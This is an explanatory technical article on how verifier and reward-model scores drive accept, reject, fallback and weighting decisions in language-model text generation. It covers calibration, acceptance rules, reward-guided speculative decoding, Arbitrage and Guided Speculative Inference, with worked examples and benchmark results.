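# Turning verifier scores into accept, reject or weight decisions in text generation

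## What a verifier score is and what decisions it can drive

A language model, here called the generator, produces text by sampling, so the same prompt can yield a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A verifier is a second model, or an ordinary program, that takes a piece of this text and returns a number for its quality or correctness. A separate rule then turns that number into an action: keep the text, discard it and sample again, call a stronger model, or give the text more or less weight in a vote. Researchers call this kind of extra computation after training test-time scaling.

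### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifiers are programs that return 1 or 0, such as a test suite that runs a piece of code or a checker that compares a final number with the known solution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such checks take little compute but don't show which step went wrong. For most prompts no such program exists, so developers train a reward model, a neural network whose output stands in for the check.

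An outcome reward model reads a whole answer and returns one score. To train one, developers usually sample many answers to questions with known solutions, label each answer 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if not, and fit a classifier to the labels (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*). The classifier's output approximates the probability that an answer is correct.

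A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so it can score an unfinished answer. To compare finished answers, the step scores of each answer have to be combined into one number. Lee and colleagues take the minimum, so steps scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95 give an answer score of 0.7, whereas the product would be about 0.6. They found only marginal differences between using the minimum, the average, the product and the last step's score. With a fixed cutoff, however, the choice can change the decision, since a cutoff of 0.65 accepts this answer under the minimum but rejects it under the product.

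Both kinds also come in a generative form, in which a language model writes a check of the answer and ends with a verdict of "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Lee and colleagues average it over 10 or 16 separately written checks.

### Score scales

A score from a classifier or a Yes/No verdict lies between 0 and 1, while other verifiers use a grading scale. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model grades an agent's work from 1 to 20. A standard judge of this type reports only the most probable grade, which loses information. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 27% of comparisons ended in a tie. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the grades, weighted by their probabilities. If the model puts 60% on grade 15 and 40% on grade 20, the standard judge reports 15, while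 the average is 17, or 0.84 after rescaling to the 0–1 range. Using 20 grade tokens instead of one raised the share of pairs the verifier ordered correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

Rescaling a score to 0–1 doesn't make it a probability. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied Kwok and colleagues' method to 180 agent runs on 36 tasks, each with some passing and some failing runs. Of the 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, and none exceeded 0.625. Anyone who read these scores as probabilities and set a cutoff of 0.7 would have rejected every run, including the successful ones.

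Reward models trained on human preferences usually have no fixed range at all. Most follow the Bradley–Terry model, which ties scores to pairwise choices: the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 imply an 88% preference for A, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Only the gap matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single such score has no meaning as a probability, and that uses such as routing or safety gating need an extra calibration step. There is a further difficulty when the training data contain comparisons of poems with poems and code with code but never of one with the other. In that case, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, nothing in the data supports comparing a poem's score with a program's.

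One remedy is to set the zero point explicitly. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) choose a baseline response for each prompt, assign it a score of 0, and score every other response by its log-odds of beating the baseline. A score of 2 then means an estimated 88% chance of beating the baseline, which is different from the probability that the response is correct.

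### Four uses of a score

Suppose a generator answers an arithmetic question four times. In order, it writes 12 (score 0.1), 12 (score 0.4), 15 (score 0.8) and 12 (score 0.4).

Rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time until a rule accepts one. With a cutoff of 0.4, it discards the first answer of 12 and returns the second answer of 12, so the generator never writes the answer 15. Liu and colleagues and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) both warn that many papers on training from human feedback use "rejection sampling" to mean drawing a batch and keeping the top scorer.

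With a fallback, the same cutoff rejects the first 12, but a stronger model that uses more compute writes the replacement. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies this method at each reasoning step.

Best-of-N draws a fixed number of candidates and returns the one with the highest score, here 15. Beam search, a related method, keeps the several best unfinished answers at each step and extends them.

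Weighted voting uses the scores of all candidates. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for comparison that adds up the scores of equivalent answers. The answer 12 gets 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is 53% of the total weight, and wins over 15, which gets 0.8. This method needs a reliable check that two answers are equivalent, and Kim and colleagues found that accuracy drops considerably as that check gets worse.

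These uses differ in how much information they need from the score. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, observe that ranking needs only the order, which any increasing transformation preserves. Squaring the four scores gives 0.01, 0.16, 0.64 and 0.16, and best-of-N still returns 15. Rejection sampling with the cutoff left at 0.4 now skips both early 12s and returns 15. The vote also changes to 15, since 12 totals only 0.33 against 0.64 for 15.

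Some systems combine these uses. Kim and colleagues generate many answers in parallel and stop as soon as any answer's score reaches a threshold. If none does, they return the highest-scoring final answer.

### Acceptance rules

For the two uses that accept or reject a single candidate, an acceptance rule $w(s)$ gives the probability of keeping a candidate with score $s$. The table lists the common rules and the probability that each keeps a candidate with a score of 0.4, using arbitrary settings for the rules.

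| Rule | $w(s)$ | Chance of keeping a score of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $p$ | 0.50 (with $p = 0.5$) |
| Clipped linear | $\min(1, \max(0, s))$ | 0.40 |
| Step (hard threshold) | 1 if $s \ge \delta$, otherwise 0 | 0 (with $\delta = 0.8$) |
| Logistic | $1 / (1 + e^{-\alpha(s - \delta)})$ | 0.27 (with $\alpha = 10$, $\delta = 0.5$) |
| Exponential | $e^{(s - s_{\max})/\beta}$ | 0.14 (with $\beta = 0.2$, $s_{\max} = 0.8$) |

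The first four rules appear in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding*, along with a variant, $s/(1+s)$, that keeps a candidate with probability at most 1/2 when scores don't exceed 1. The constant rule ignores the score and is useful mainly as a control. The clipped linear rule uses the score as the probability of keeping a candidate. This makes sense on a 0–1 scale but much less on an unbounded one, where the rule keeps everything above 1 and nothing below 0. In the logistic rule, $\delta$ is the score at which a candidate has an even chance of being kept, and $\alpha$ sets the steepness of the curve, which is practically a step when $\alpha$ is very large.

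The exponential rule comes from Liu and colleagues. They want each text to appear with probability proportional to the generator's own probability times $e^{s/\beta}$. That multiplier can exceed 1, so they divide it by its largest possible value, $e^{s_{\max}/\beta}$, to get a valid acceptance probability. When $\beta$ is near 0, only the highest-scoring text is accepted, and raising $\beta$ lets more texts through until nearly all are accepted. The maximum score over all possible texts is unknown, so they estimate the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled responses.

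To apply a value $w(s)$ between 0 and 1, the program draws a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the candidate if $u \le w(s)$. If $w(s) = 0.4$, it keeps the candidate in 40% of cases. The step rule needs no random draw because its only values are 0 and 1, so a candidate with a given score always gets the same decision.

Some rules fall in between. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes a threshold on a toxicity score with a floor, so that a text that fails the threshold still has a small probability $\epsilon$ of being accepted. The floor guarantees that no text becomes less than $\epsilon$ times as likely as it was under the generator alone. For a text of $n$ tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the loss per token, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, can therefore rise by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. With $\epsilon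 = 0.0001$ and 100 tokens, the maximum rise is about 0.09.

### Why the acceptance rate fixes the cost

Averaging $w(s)$ over everything the generator might write gives the overall acceptance rate:

$$Z = \sum_s P(s)\, w(s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that a candidate receives the score $s$. Let $E$ be the expected number of draws per returned answer in rejection sampling. Every returned answer takes at least one draw. With probability $1 - Z$ the rule rejects the first draw and the process starts over, which takes another $E$ draws on average. So $E = 1 + (1 - Z)E$, which gives $E = 1/Z$.

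The average number of draws, $1/Z$, depends on the shape of $w$ only through the overall acceptance rate $Z$. A step rule and a logistic rule that each keep 30% of candidates both need 3.3 draws on average, even if they return very different answers. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to measure compute, counting each draw as one generation and one verification. Individual runs vary, and at $Z = 0.3$ about 3% of them need more than ten draws. If the cutoff is higher than the score of any candidate the generator can produce, $Z$ is 0 and the loop never ends.

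With a fallback, the draft model writes each step once, and $1 - Z$ is the share of steps that require a call to the stronger model. Best-of-N has no acceptance rate and always takes N draws.

### A worked example

In this example, a generator answers one prompt correctly 40% of the time. The verifier gives only three scores, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and each score equals the true chance that a candidate with that score is correct. Multiplying the probability of each score by the score itself gives the share of all candidates that receive that score and are correct. The other candidates with that score are wrong.

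| Score | Probability | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A step rule with its cutoff at 0.8 keeps 60% of the correct candidates (0.24 out of 0.40), which is its true positive rate. It keeps 10% of the wrong candidates (0.06 out of 0.60), which is its false positive rate. Of the candidates it keeps, 80% are correct (0.24 out of 0.30), which is its precision. Rejection sampling returns a kept candidate, so its accuracy on this prompt equals the precision.

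The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that the rule accepts. People often confuse it with the share of returned answers that are wrong. Here the rule accepts 10% of the wrong candidates, and 20% of the answers it returns are wrong.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cutoff changes. The cutoff of 0.8 gives the point (0.1, 0.6), a cutoff of 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.9), and a cutoff of 0.1 keeps everything, which gives (1, 1). Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, this curve and the generator's own accuracy are enough to calculate the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N.

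Scores are calibrated when they match how often candidates are correct. They do in the example, where exactly 80% of the candidates scored 0.8 are correct. Park and colleagues use two standard measures of miscalibration. Expected calibration error, which is 0 here, groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its actual success rate. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). It is 0.156 here, because even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 differs from the outcome by 0.2 when the candidate is correct and by 0.8 when it is wrong.

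A verifier can be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing between candidates. One that gave every candidate on this prompt a score of 0.4 would also have zero calibration error, but its Brier score of 0.24 would show the difference.

Real scores are rarely this well calibrated. Park and colleagues interpreted process reward scores as the chance that the generator will eventually reach a correct answer, and found that they were often too high, particularly for weak generators and hard problems. Part of the reason is that this chance depends on which model continues the text, and the reward model doesn't receive this information. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tested recalibrated scores from one process reward model with six generators. Recalibration generally reduced the error, except where the original scores were already well calibrated.

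## The case for a hard threshold with a stronger model as fallback

When a stronger model rewrites every rejected draft, each rejection uses one call to that model and replaces the draft with text whose expected quality is that model's average. The acceptance rule therefore determines which drafts receive a limited number of calls, and under simple assumptions a hard threshold is the best rule. The main method of this kind, reward-guided speculative decoding (RSD), grew out of an older technique that uses no verifier score.

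### Acceptance by likelihood ratio

A language model needs a full pass to write each token, but it can compute the probabilities of several existing tokens in a single pass. Speculative decoding exploits this difference. In each round, as described in *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), a small draft model writes $K$ tokens, and the stronger model computes its own probabilities for all of them in one pass. The program then checks the tokens in order until it rejects one. If it rejects none, it adds one more token from the stronger model, so a round yields between 1 and $K+1$ tokens.

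The program accepts a token $a$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(a)}{d(a)}\right)$$

where $d(a)$ is the draft model's probability for the token and $p(a)$ is the stronger model's. Suppose the draft model writes "so" with probability 0.7 and "thus" with probability 0.3, while the stronger model gives each word 0.5. The program accepts a drafted "so" with probability 0.5/0.7, or 71%, and always accepts "thus". Accepted drafts contribute 0.5 for "so" and 0.3 for "thus". In the other 20% of cases the program draws a replacement from what is left of $p$ after subtracting $d$ and ignoring negative values, which here is all on "thus". The totals are 0.5 and 0.5, exactly the stronger model's own probabilities.

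That exactness depends on how the program draws the replacement. If it drew from the stronger model's full distribution, the totals would be 0.6 and 0.4. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this simpler variant as approximate but widely used. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) cites the standard result that the acceptance rate equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is 0.2 in the example.

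The likelihood test measures agreement in wording. In the example, the program throws away two of every seven drafted "so"s, although a proof reads equally well with either word. The test also reproduces the stronger model's mistakes. On CN Middle School 24, a mathematics test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 75.2% of questions correctly, and the 7-billion-parameter version answered 72.3%. Speculative decoding with the smaller model as the drafter scored 73.3%, lower than the smaller model alone.

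### Replacing the likelihood ratio with a score

Liao, Xu and colleagues, who reported those figures in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, let a process reward model make the decision instead. RSD handles one reasoning step at a time:

1. The draft model writes a step, which ends at the first blank line.
2. The process reward model reads the prompt, the steps so far and the new step, and gives the new step a score between 0 and 1.
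3. If the score reaches the cutoff, usually 0.7, the program keeps the step.
4. Otherwise the program deletes the step, and the fallback writes a new one from the same point.

The stronger model's step goes into the answer without being scored or compared with the draft it replaces. On CN Middle School 24, RSD scored 78.2%, higher than either model alone.

A particular step $y$ can enter the answer in two ways. Either the draft model writes it and the rule keeps it, or the rule rejects some other draft and the fallback writes $y$. Adding the two probabilities gives the output distribution, a mixture of the two models:

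$$P_{\text{out}}(y) = w(s(y))\,P_{\text{draft}}(y) + (1 - Z)\,P_{\text{fallback}}(y)$$

Here $s(y)$ is the step's score, $w$ is the acceptance rule and $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate, all given the text written so far. Liao and colleagues list five candidates for $w$ that use only the score, including the step and logistic rules. They also suggest rules based on the likelihood ratio, such as $\min(1, \alpha P_{\text{fallback}}/P_{\text{draft}})$, or on the ratio multiplied by the score. With $\alpha = 1$, the first of these is the acceptance test of ordinary speculative decoding, but RSD draws its replacement from the fallback's full distribution, so the output would match the fallback only approximately.

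### Why a step rule makes the best use of a limited number of calls

Let $R$ be the average score of the steps that the fallback writes. A program that called the fallback every time would have an average score of $R$. Each draft with score $s$ that the rule keeps changes this by $s - R$, so the average score becomes

$$V = R + \sum_s P(s)\,w(s)\,(s - R)$$

With no limit on calls, the best rule keeps every draft that scores above $R$ and rejects every draft below it. Keeping a draft half the time has no advantage, because if keeping it helps at all, always keeping it helps more.

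Suppose the budget allows calls to the stronger model on at most a share $\gamma$ of steps. The rule must then keep at least $1 - \gamma$ of the drafts, even if some score below $R$. If it rejects a draft that scores higher than one it keeps, swapping the two raises $V$ without changing the number of calls. The best rule therefore keeps the highest-scoring drafts, which makes it a step rule.

The formal proof attaches a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the budget. It measures how much $V$ would rise per unit of extra budget, and it is 0 when the budget has room to spare. Each $w(s)$ then contributes $P(s)(s - R + \lambda)$, so the best rule keeps a draft when

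$$s \ge R - \lambda$$

A tighter budget means a larger $\lambda$ and a lower cutoff.

In the printed proof, the cutoff is $R + \lambda$ because the budget constraint enters with the wrong sign. A tighter budget would then raise the cutoff and lead to more calls. The proof's last line also reverses the inequality, so it accepts drafts below the cutoff. Both look like slips, since the proposition in the main text has the right direction and the algorithm follows it.

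A second problem is that the proposition sets the cutoff to the largest value that satisfies the budget, which is correct only when the budget binds. If the budget allows a call on every step, the largest permissible cutoff rejects every draft, including those that score above $R$.

When many drafts score exactly at the cutoff, accepting all of them may leave some of the fallback budget unused, while rejecting all of them may exceed it. The optimal rule then accepts a random fraction of the tied drafts, along with every draft above the cutoff, and rejects the rest.

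### The worked example with a fallback

Suppose the draft model is the generator from the earlier example, which produces drafts with calibrated scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 at probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the fallback is right 70% of the time. If the fallback can be called on at most 60% of prompts, the rule has to keep at least 40% of drafts.

| Rule | Drafts kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
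| Constant, $p = 0.4$ | 40% | 58.0% |
| Clipped linear | 40% | 66.4% |
| Logistic, $\alpha = 10$, $\delta = 0.47$ | 40% | 69.3% |
| Step, keeping every 0.8 and a third of the 0.4s | 40% | 70.0% |
| Step, keeping every 0.8 | 30% | 73.0% |
| Step, keeping a third of the 0.8s | 10% | 71.0% |
| Fallback alone | 0% | 70.0% |

The first step rule is as accurate as the fallback alone, with 60% of the calls. A pure step couldn't do this. A cutoff of 0.8 would require calls on 70% of prompts, and a cutoff of 0.4 would keep 60% of drafts but give only 64% correct answers.

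If the budget rises to 70%, the program can reject every draft scored 0.4, and accuracy reaches 73%. This is higher than the fallback's 70% because the drafts it still keeps are right 80% of the time. Calling the fallback even more often replaces those drafts with answers that are right less often, so accuracy falls to 71% when the rule keeps only the top 10% of drafts. Raising the budget from 60% to 70% adds three points of accuracy, so the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.3 and the cutoff is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. With the printed sign, the cutoff would be 1.0, which would reject every draft and exceed the budget.

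The rule $s/(1+s)$ has no setting to adjust and keeps only 26% of drafts here. With this rule, 66.6% of answers are correct, compared with 72.6% for a step rule that keeps the same share of drafts.

Liao and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for every rule that never keeps a lower score more often than a higher one. If the fallback's average score is at least as high as the draft model's average, $D$, then RSD's average is at least $D$ too. The gain over the draft model splits into two parts:

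$$V - D = \operatorname{Cov}(w(s), s) + (1 - Z)(R - D)$$

The second part depends only on how often the program calls the fallback, so it is 0.18 for every rule that keeps 40% of drafts. The covariance measures how well the rule concentrates acceptance on high scores. It is 0 for the constant rule, 0.084 for the linear rule, 0.113 for the logistic rule and 0.12 for the step. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the score at all, and a steep logistic curve is only 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the step.

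These results concern the average score of a single step. They apply to the correctness of answers only as far as the score tracks it, and they don't cover how one step affects the next.

### Accuracy and compute in practice

The main experiments used models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with Skywork's process reward models. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, mostly mathematics and science, with the cutoff at 0.7.

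| Draft / fallback / verifier | Fallback alone | Speculative decoding | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B / 7B / 7B | 65.3 | 64.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B / 72B / 7B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B / 1.5B | 59.9 | 59.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B / 7B | 59.9 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3 1B / 8B / 7B | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.9 |

Speculative decoding in theory reproduces the fallback exactly, so its column in the table gives a rough idea of the noise. Its averages differ from the fallback's by 0.3 to 0.8 points, which Liao and colleagues attribute to floating-point errors. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap for the first pair was four points. Most of RSD's gains over the fallback are no larger than these differences, so the gains are weak evidence that RSD is more accurate.

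The savings in compute are much clearer than the gain in accuracy. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, RSD with a 7B draft model and a 72B fallback scored 88.0%, against 85.6% for the 72B model alone, and used about 4.4 times fewer floating-point operations (FLOPs). That estimate counts two operations per parameter for every token and includes the verifier. The accuracy difference is 2.4 points, or 12 problems. For two independent runs at these accuracies, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, so the result is compatible with no gain. Even without a gain, matching the 72B model with less than a quarter of its compute would be a good result.

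The savings come from easy questions. With the 7B fallback, the 1.5B draft model wrote every step for 48% of the MATH500 questions. The share was 84% at the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 19% at the hardest. Ordinary speculative decoding runs both models on every question.

### The threshold sweep

With the same pair and a 7B verifier, accuracy on MATH500 was 83.6% at a cutoff of 0.6, 84.6% at 0.7, 83.6% at 0.8 and 83.4% at 0.9. The fallback alone scored 83.2%. The theory predicts a peak at an intermediate cutoff, since a cutoff can be too strict or too lenient, but the score at 0.7 is only five questions higher than at 0.6 or 0.8.

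Under the theory, the cutoff should also be higher when the fallback is better, because $R$ is higher. The sweep gives some support for this. With a 1.5B draft model, a 1.5B verifier and a 7B fallback, the six-benchmark average peaked at 65.9% with a cutoff of 0.7. With a 72B fallback, the average kept rising from 68.6% at 0.6 to 71.8% at 0.9, the same score as the fallback alone.

On GPQA Diamond, accuracy for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 pair with the 1.5B verifier was 22.2%, 31.3%, 23.7% and 28.3% at the four cutoffs. These swings are probably noise, because a real effect of the cutoff is unlikely to raise, lower and then raise accuracy again by several points. Liao and colleagues also report results with the best cutoff for each task, but they picked those cutoffs on the same benchmarks, which makes the results look better than they would on new questions.

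### The comparison of acceptance rules

The most direct test of the step rule is an ablation by Liao and colleagues, who compared the candidate rules using a 1.5B draft model, a 7B fallback and a 7B verifier, with similar inference compute. Every rule did better than the draft model alone. The constant rule did worst. The step rule did best, and it was the only one they singled out as surpassing the fallback alone.

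This order agrees with the theory, but the evidence for it is thin. The ablation covers one combination of models and a handful of rules, and the paper's text and tables give no uncertainty intervals. The constant rule's poor result shows only that the score carries useful information. It is harder to tell whether a step beats a steep logistic curve, because the two were less than a point apart in the worked example, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

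It's also unclear how closely the two rules matched in compute. With scores from 0 to 1, $s/(1+s)$ keeps at most half of all drafts. At a cutoff of 0.7, the step rule kept every draft on 48% of the MATH500 questions and presumably many drafts on the others, so it probably kept well over half overall. Either the match was loose or the step rule ran with a stricter cutoff than usual. Liao and colleagues suggest that a smooth rule might cope better with a noisy verifier, and leave other rules to future work.

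### Where RSD did worse

On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 open-ended prompts, RSD won 18.85% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. The Llama 8B fallback alone won 24.47%, and the 1B draft model alone won 7.09%. In RSD, the draft model wrote 65% of the tokens without intervention. Mixing the two models' win rates in that proportion would give about 13%, so using the score to decide when to call the fallback helped, although RSD still fell well short of the fallback alone.

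The setup explains part of the shortfall. No process reward model for general text was available, so Liao and colleagues scored individual steps with an outcome reward model, which is meant for whole answers. They also set the cutoff at 0 without much tuning, even though that model's scores have no fixed range or natural zero.

The results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 pair are less clear. With the 7B verifier, RSD averaged 59.4%, below the fallback's 59.9%, and on MATH500 it scored 75.0% against 77.4%. With the smaller 1.5B verifier, RSD averaged 61.8%, but its lead over the fallback came from one benchmark, the science and engineering part of the multiple-choice test MMLU, where it scored 71.6% against 57.4%. Without that benchmark, RSD averages 59.8% and the fallback 60.4%.

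On that benchmark the draft model was probably the stronger of the two, since a majority vote over 16 of its answers scored 67.2%. As the cutoff rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and the fallback did more of the work, RSD's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 59.3%. The formula for $V$ predicts this, because a weak fallback means a low $R$, and the cutoff should then be low too. A fixed cutoff of 0.7 can't adjust to the strength of the fallback.

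### A threshold on the expected gain

$R$ is the fallback's average score for one context, meaning the prompt and the steps so far. It is high for an easy step and low for a hard one. When all contexts share one budget for fallback calls, the argument above still gives a step rule, but the rule now calls the fallback when the expected gain from a call, $R - s$, exceeds $\lambda$. The draft's score $s$ alone no longer determines the decision.

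Suppose one draft scores 0.6 on an easy step, where the fallback would average 0.95, and another scores 0.3 on a hard step, where the fallback would also average 0.3. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 keeps the first draft and calls the fallback on the second. That call gains nothing, while calling it on the first would have gained 0.35.

*Arbitrage* (Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) measured how often RSD makes such useless calls. When the fixed cutoff rejected a step, the fallback's replacement scored higher only about 40% of the time, and changing the cutoff barely affected this share. If 70% of steps went to the fallback, about 40% of all steps were rewritten without any gain. In some cases the verifier had given a correct draft a low score, and in others both models made the same mistake on a hard step.

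Their method, Arbitrage, keeps the hard threshold but applies it to a prediction. In the ideal version, the program scores both steps, computes the advantage $\Delta = s_{\text{fallback}} - s_{\text{draft}}$ and uses the fallback's step when $\Delta$ exceeds a cutoff. Maheswaran and colleagues prove, by a swap argument like the one above, that this gives the highest total score for a given number of rewrites. They too assume that a choice at one step doesn't affect later steps. The ideal version is useless in practice because computing $\Delta$ requires the call to the fallback model that the method is meant to avoid.

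They therefore trained a 1.5B model, called the router, to estimate the probability that the fallback's step would score higher than the draft. To make the training data, they took 30,000 mathematics questions, had the draft and fallback models each write the next step from the same starting point, and labelled each pair by which step scored higher. The router takes only the context and the draft as input. When its estimate exceeds the cutoff, the program calls the fallback.

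Across two benchmarks and three pairs of models, the router was more accurate than RSD at nearly every acceptance rate. At equal accuracy, Arbitrage was up to 1.62 times as fast as RSD on MATH500 and up to 1.97 times as fast on OlympiadBench. These speedups come from measured running times, so they are stronger evidence than an estimate in FLOPs.

The router's predictions were rather poor. Their rank correlation with the true advantage was only 0.15, and the router correctly classified about 70% of the steps to keep and 73% of the steps to rewrite. This rough estimate still worked better than the draft's own score, which suggests that RSD's main weakness was the quantity it applied the threshold to. The router requires extra training, since Maheswaran and colleagues fine-tuned a separate one for each pair of models.

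### Guided Speculative Inference

A second successor softens part of the decision. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, have the draft model write $n$ candidates for each step. The program gives each one an adjusted score that combines the verifier's score with the likelihood ratio:

$$\tilde{s} = s + \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{P_{\text{fallback}}(y)}{P_{\text{draft}}(y)}$$

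The program then draws one candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\tilde{s}}$, so candidates with higher adjusted scores are more likely to be chosen. If the drawn candidate's adjusted score is at least 0.5, the program keeps it. Otherwise the fallback writes $n$ candidates, and the program draws one of those with weights $e^{\beta s}$. The decision to call the fallback is still a hard threshold, even though the program chooses among candidates by weighted sampling. Geuter and colleagues use $\beta = 20$, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.05$ in the exponential rule described earlier, where $\beta$ divides the score.

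A MATH500 problem shows what the likelihood ratio adds. The draft model rounded 233/43 to 5.5, and the verifier gave this wrong step a score of 0.998. RSD kept it and got the wrong answer. The adjusted score was 0.148, which means the step was about 24 million times less probable under the fallback than under the draft model. The method rejected the step, and the fallback wrote 5.4186. But with the ratio, as in speculative decoding, the method sometimes rejects correct steps because the fallback would have worded them differently.

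The adjustment is meant to imitate the fallback's own distribution with each step weighted by $e^{\beta s}$. Geuter and colleagues prove that the draw among drafts approaches this distribution as $n$ grows. For $\beta = 1$ and a typical gap between the two models, 201 candidates are enough to bring the KL divergence below 0.1. But the required number grows with $e^{2\beta}$, and at the $\beta = 20$ used in the experiments, the same formula gives about $7 \times 10^{18}$ candidates. Geuter and colleagues caution that the bound may be loose. Still, it gives no practical guarantee for the version they tested, and it covers only the draw among drafts, without the threshold.

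The Guided Speculative Inference (GSI) paper compares its method with its own implementation of RSD on five benchmarks. The accuracies below are averages with 95% intervals.

| Draft / fallback | $n$ | RSD accuracy | GSI accuracy | Steps kept by RSD | Steps kept by GSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B / 7B | 4 | 57.8 ± 0.9 | 59.5 ± 0.7 | 94.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B / 7B | 16 | 58.7 ± 1.4 | 60.0 ± 1.1 | 97.3% | 82.0% |
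| Qwen3 1.7B / 14B | 4 | 60.8 ± 1.5 | 65.2 ± 0.4 | 97.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B / 14B | 16 | 60.9 ± 2.0 | 66.9 ± 0.6 | 98.2% | 91.5% |

GSI was more accurate than RSD in every row, but it also called the fallback four to seven times as often. Geuter and colleagues kept RSD's cutoff of 0.7 but used a different verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Almost every draft passed with this verifier, so RSD mostly returned the draft model's output.

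Compute alone doesn't explain the gap, though. With the Qwen3 models, GSI with four candidates took about 15 seconds per problem and scored 65.2%, while RSD with 16 candidates took about 28 seconds and scored 60.9%. The comparison doesn't include RSD with a stricter cutoff, which would have used its time on the fallback model instead of on more drafts. The results therefore show that GSI beats a badly set threshold on the verifier's score, but not whether it would beat a well-set one.

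Geuter and colleagues also compared GSI with the published results of a third method, SPECS, because it had no public code. SPECS also chooses between draft and fallback at each step. With four candidates, GSI scored 11.5 points higher than SPECS on MATH500 and 1.6 points lower on OlympiadBench. The SPECS figures come from random subsets of 100 questions, so neither difference is precise.

Without its threshold, GSI always keeps the winning draft. This version was clearly less accurate in tests, though the gap narrowed as the number of candidates $n$ grew. On MATH500, raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 1.5 led to more calls to the stronger model and higher accuracy. The cutoff that gave the best accuracy for the time spent changed with $n$.

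## The case for resampling to a threshold and the case for best-of-N

Many systems have no stronger model to call, so when the acceptance rule rejects a candidate, the same generator writes the next one. That replacement is only as likely to be correct as the generator's average answer. Rejection sampling draws candidates until one passes the cutoff, while best-of-N draws a fixed number and returns the highest scorer. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N when both average the same number of draws, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. Its advantage comes from stopping early, which a system that generates all its candidates at once can't do.

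### Accuracy and cost at a given cutoff

For one prompt, let $\pi$ be the generator's accuracy, $T$ the true positive rate at some cutoff and $F$ the false positive rate. A new candidate is correct and passes with probability $\pi T$, and it is wrong and passes with probability $(1-\pi)F$. These add up to the acceptance rate $Z$, so the expected number of draws $C$ and the accuracy $A$ of the returned answer are

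$$C = \frac{1}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}, \qquad A = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

In the worked example, $\pi$ is 0.4. At a cutoff of 0.4, $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.4$, so rejection sampling takes 1.67 draws on average and is right 60% of the time. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 increases the average to 3.33 draws and the accuracy to 80%.

To average exactly two draws, the rule has to accept half of all candidates. It keeps every candidate that scores 0.8 and a random two-thirds of those that score 0.4. Correct candidates make up 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32 of the 0.50 it keeps, so accuracy is 64%. To average three draws, it keeps every 0.8 and one in nine of the 0.4s, and accuracy is 76%.

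Two verifiers with the same ROC curve on a prompt would give the same accuracy on that prompt at every budget, even if they differed greatly in size and design.

### What one more draw adds

Suppose the rule becomes slightly stricter, and the candidates it newly rejects are correct with probability $q$. In these terms, Dorner and colleagues' formula for the gain in accuracy per extra expected draw simplifies to

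$$\frac{dA}{dC} = \frac{A - q}{C}$$

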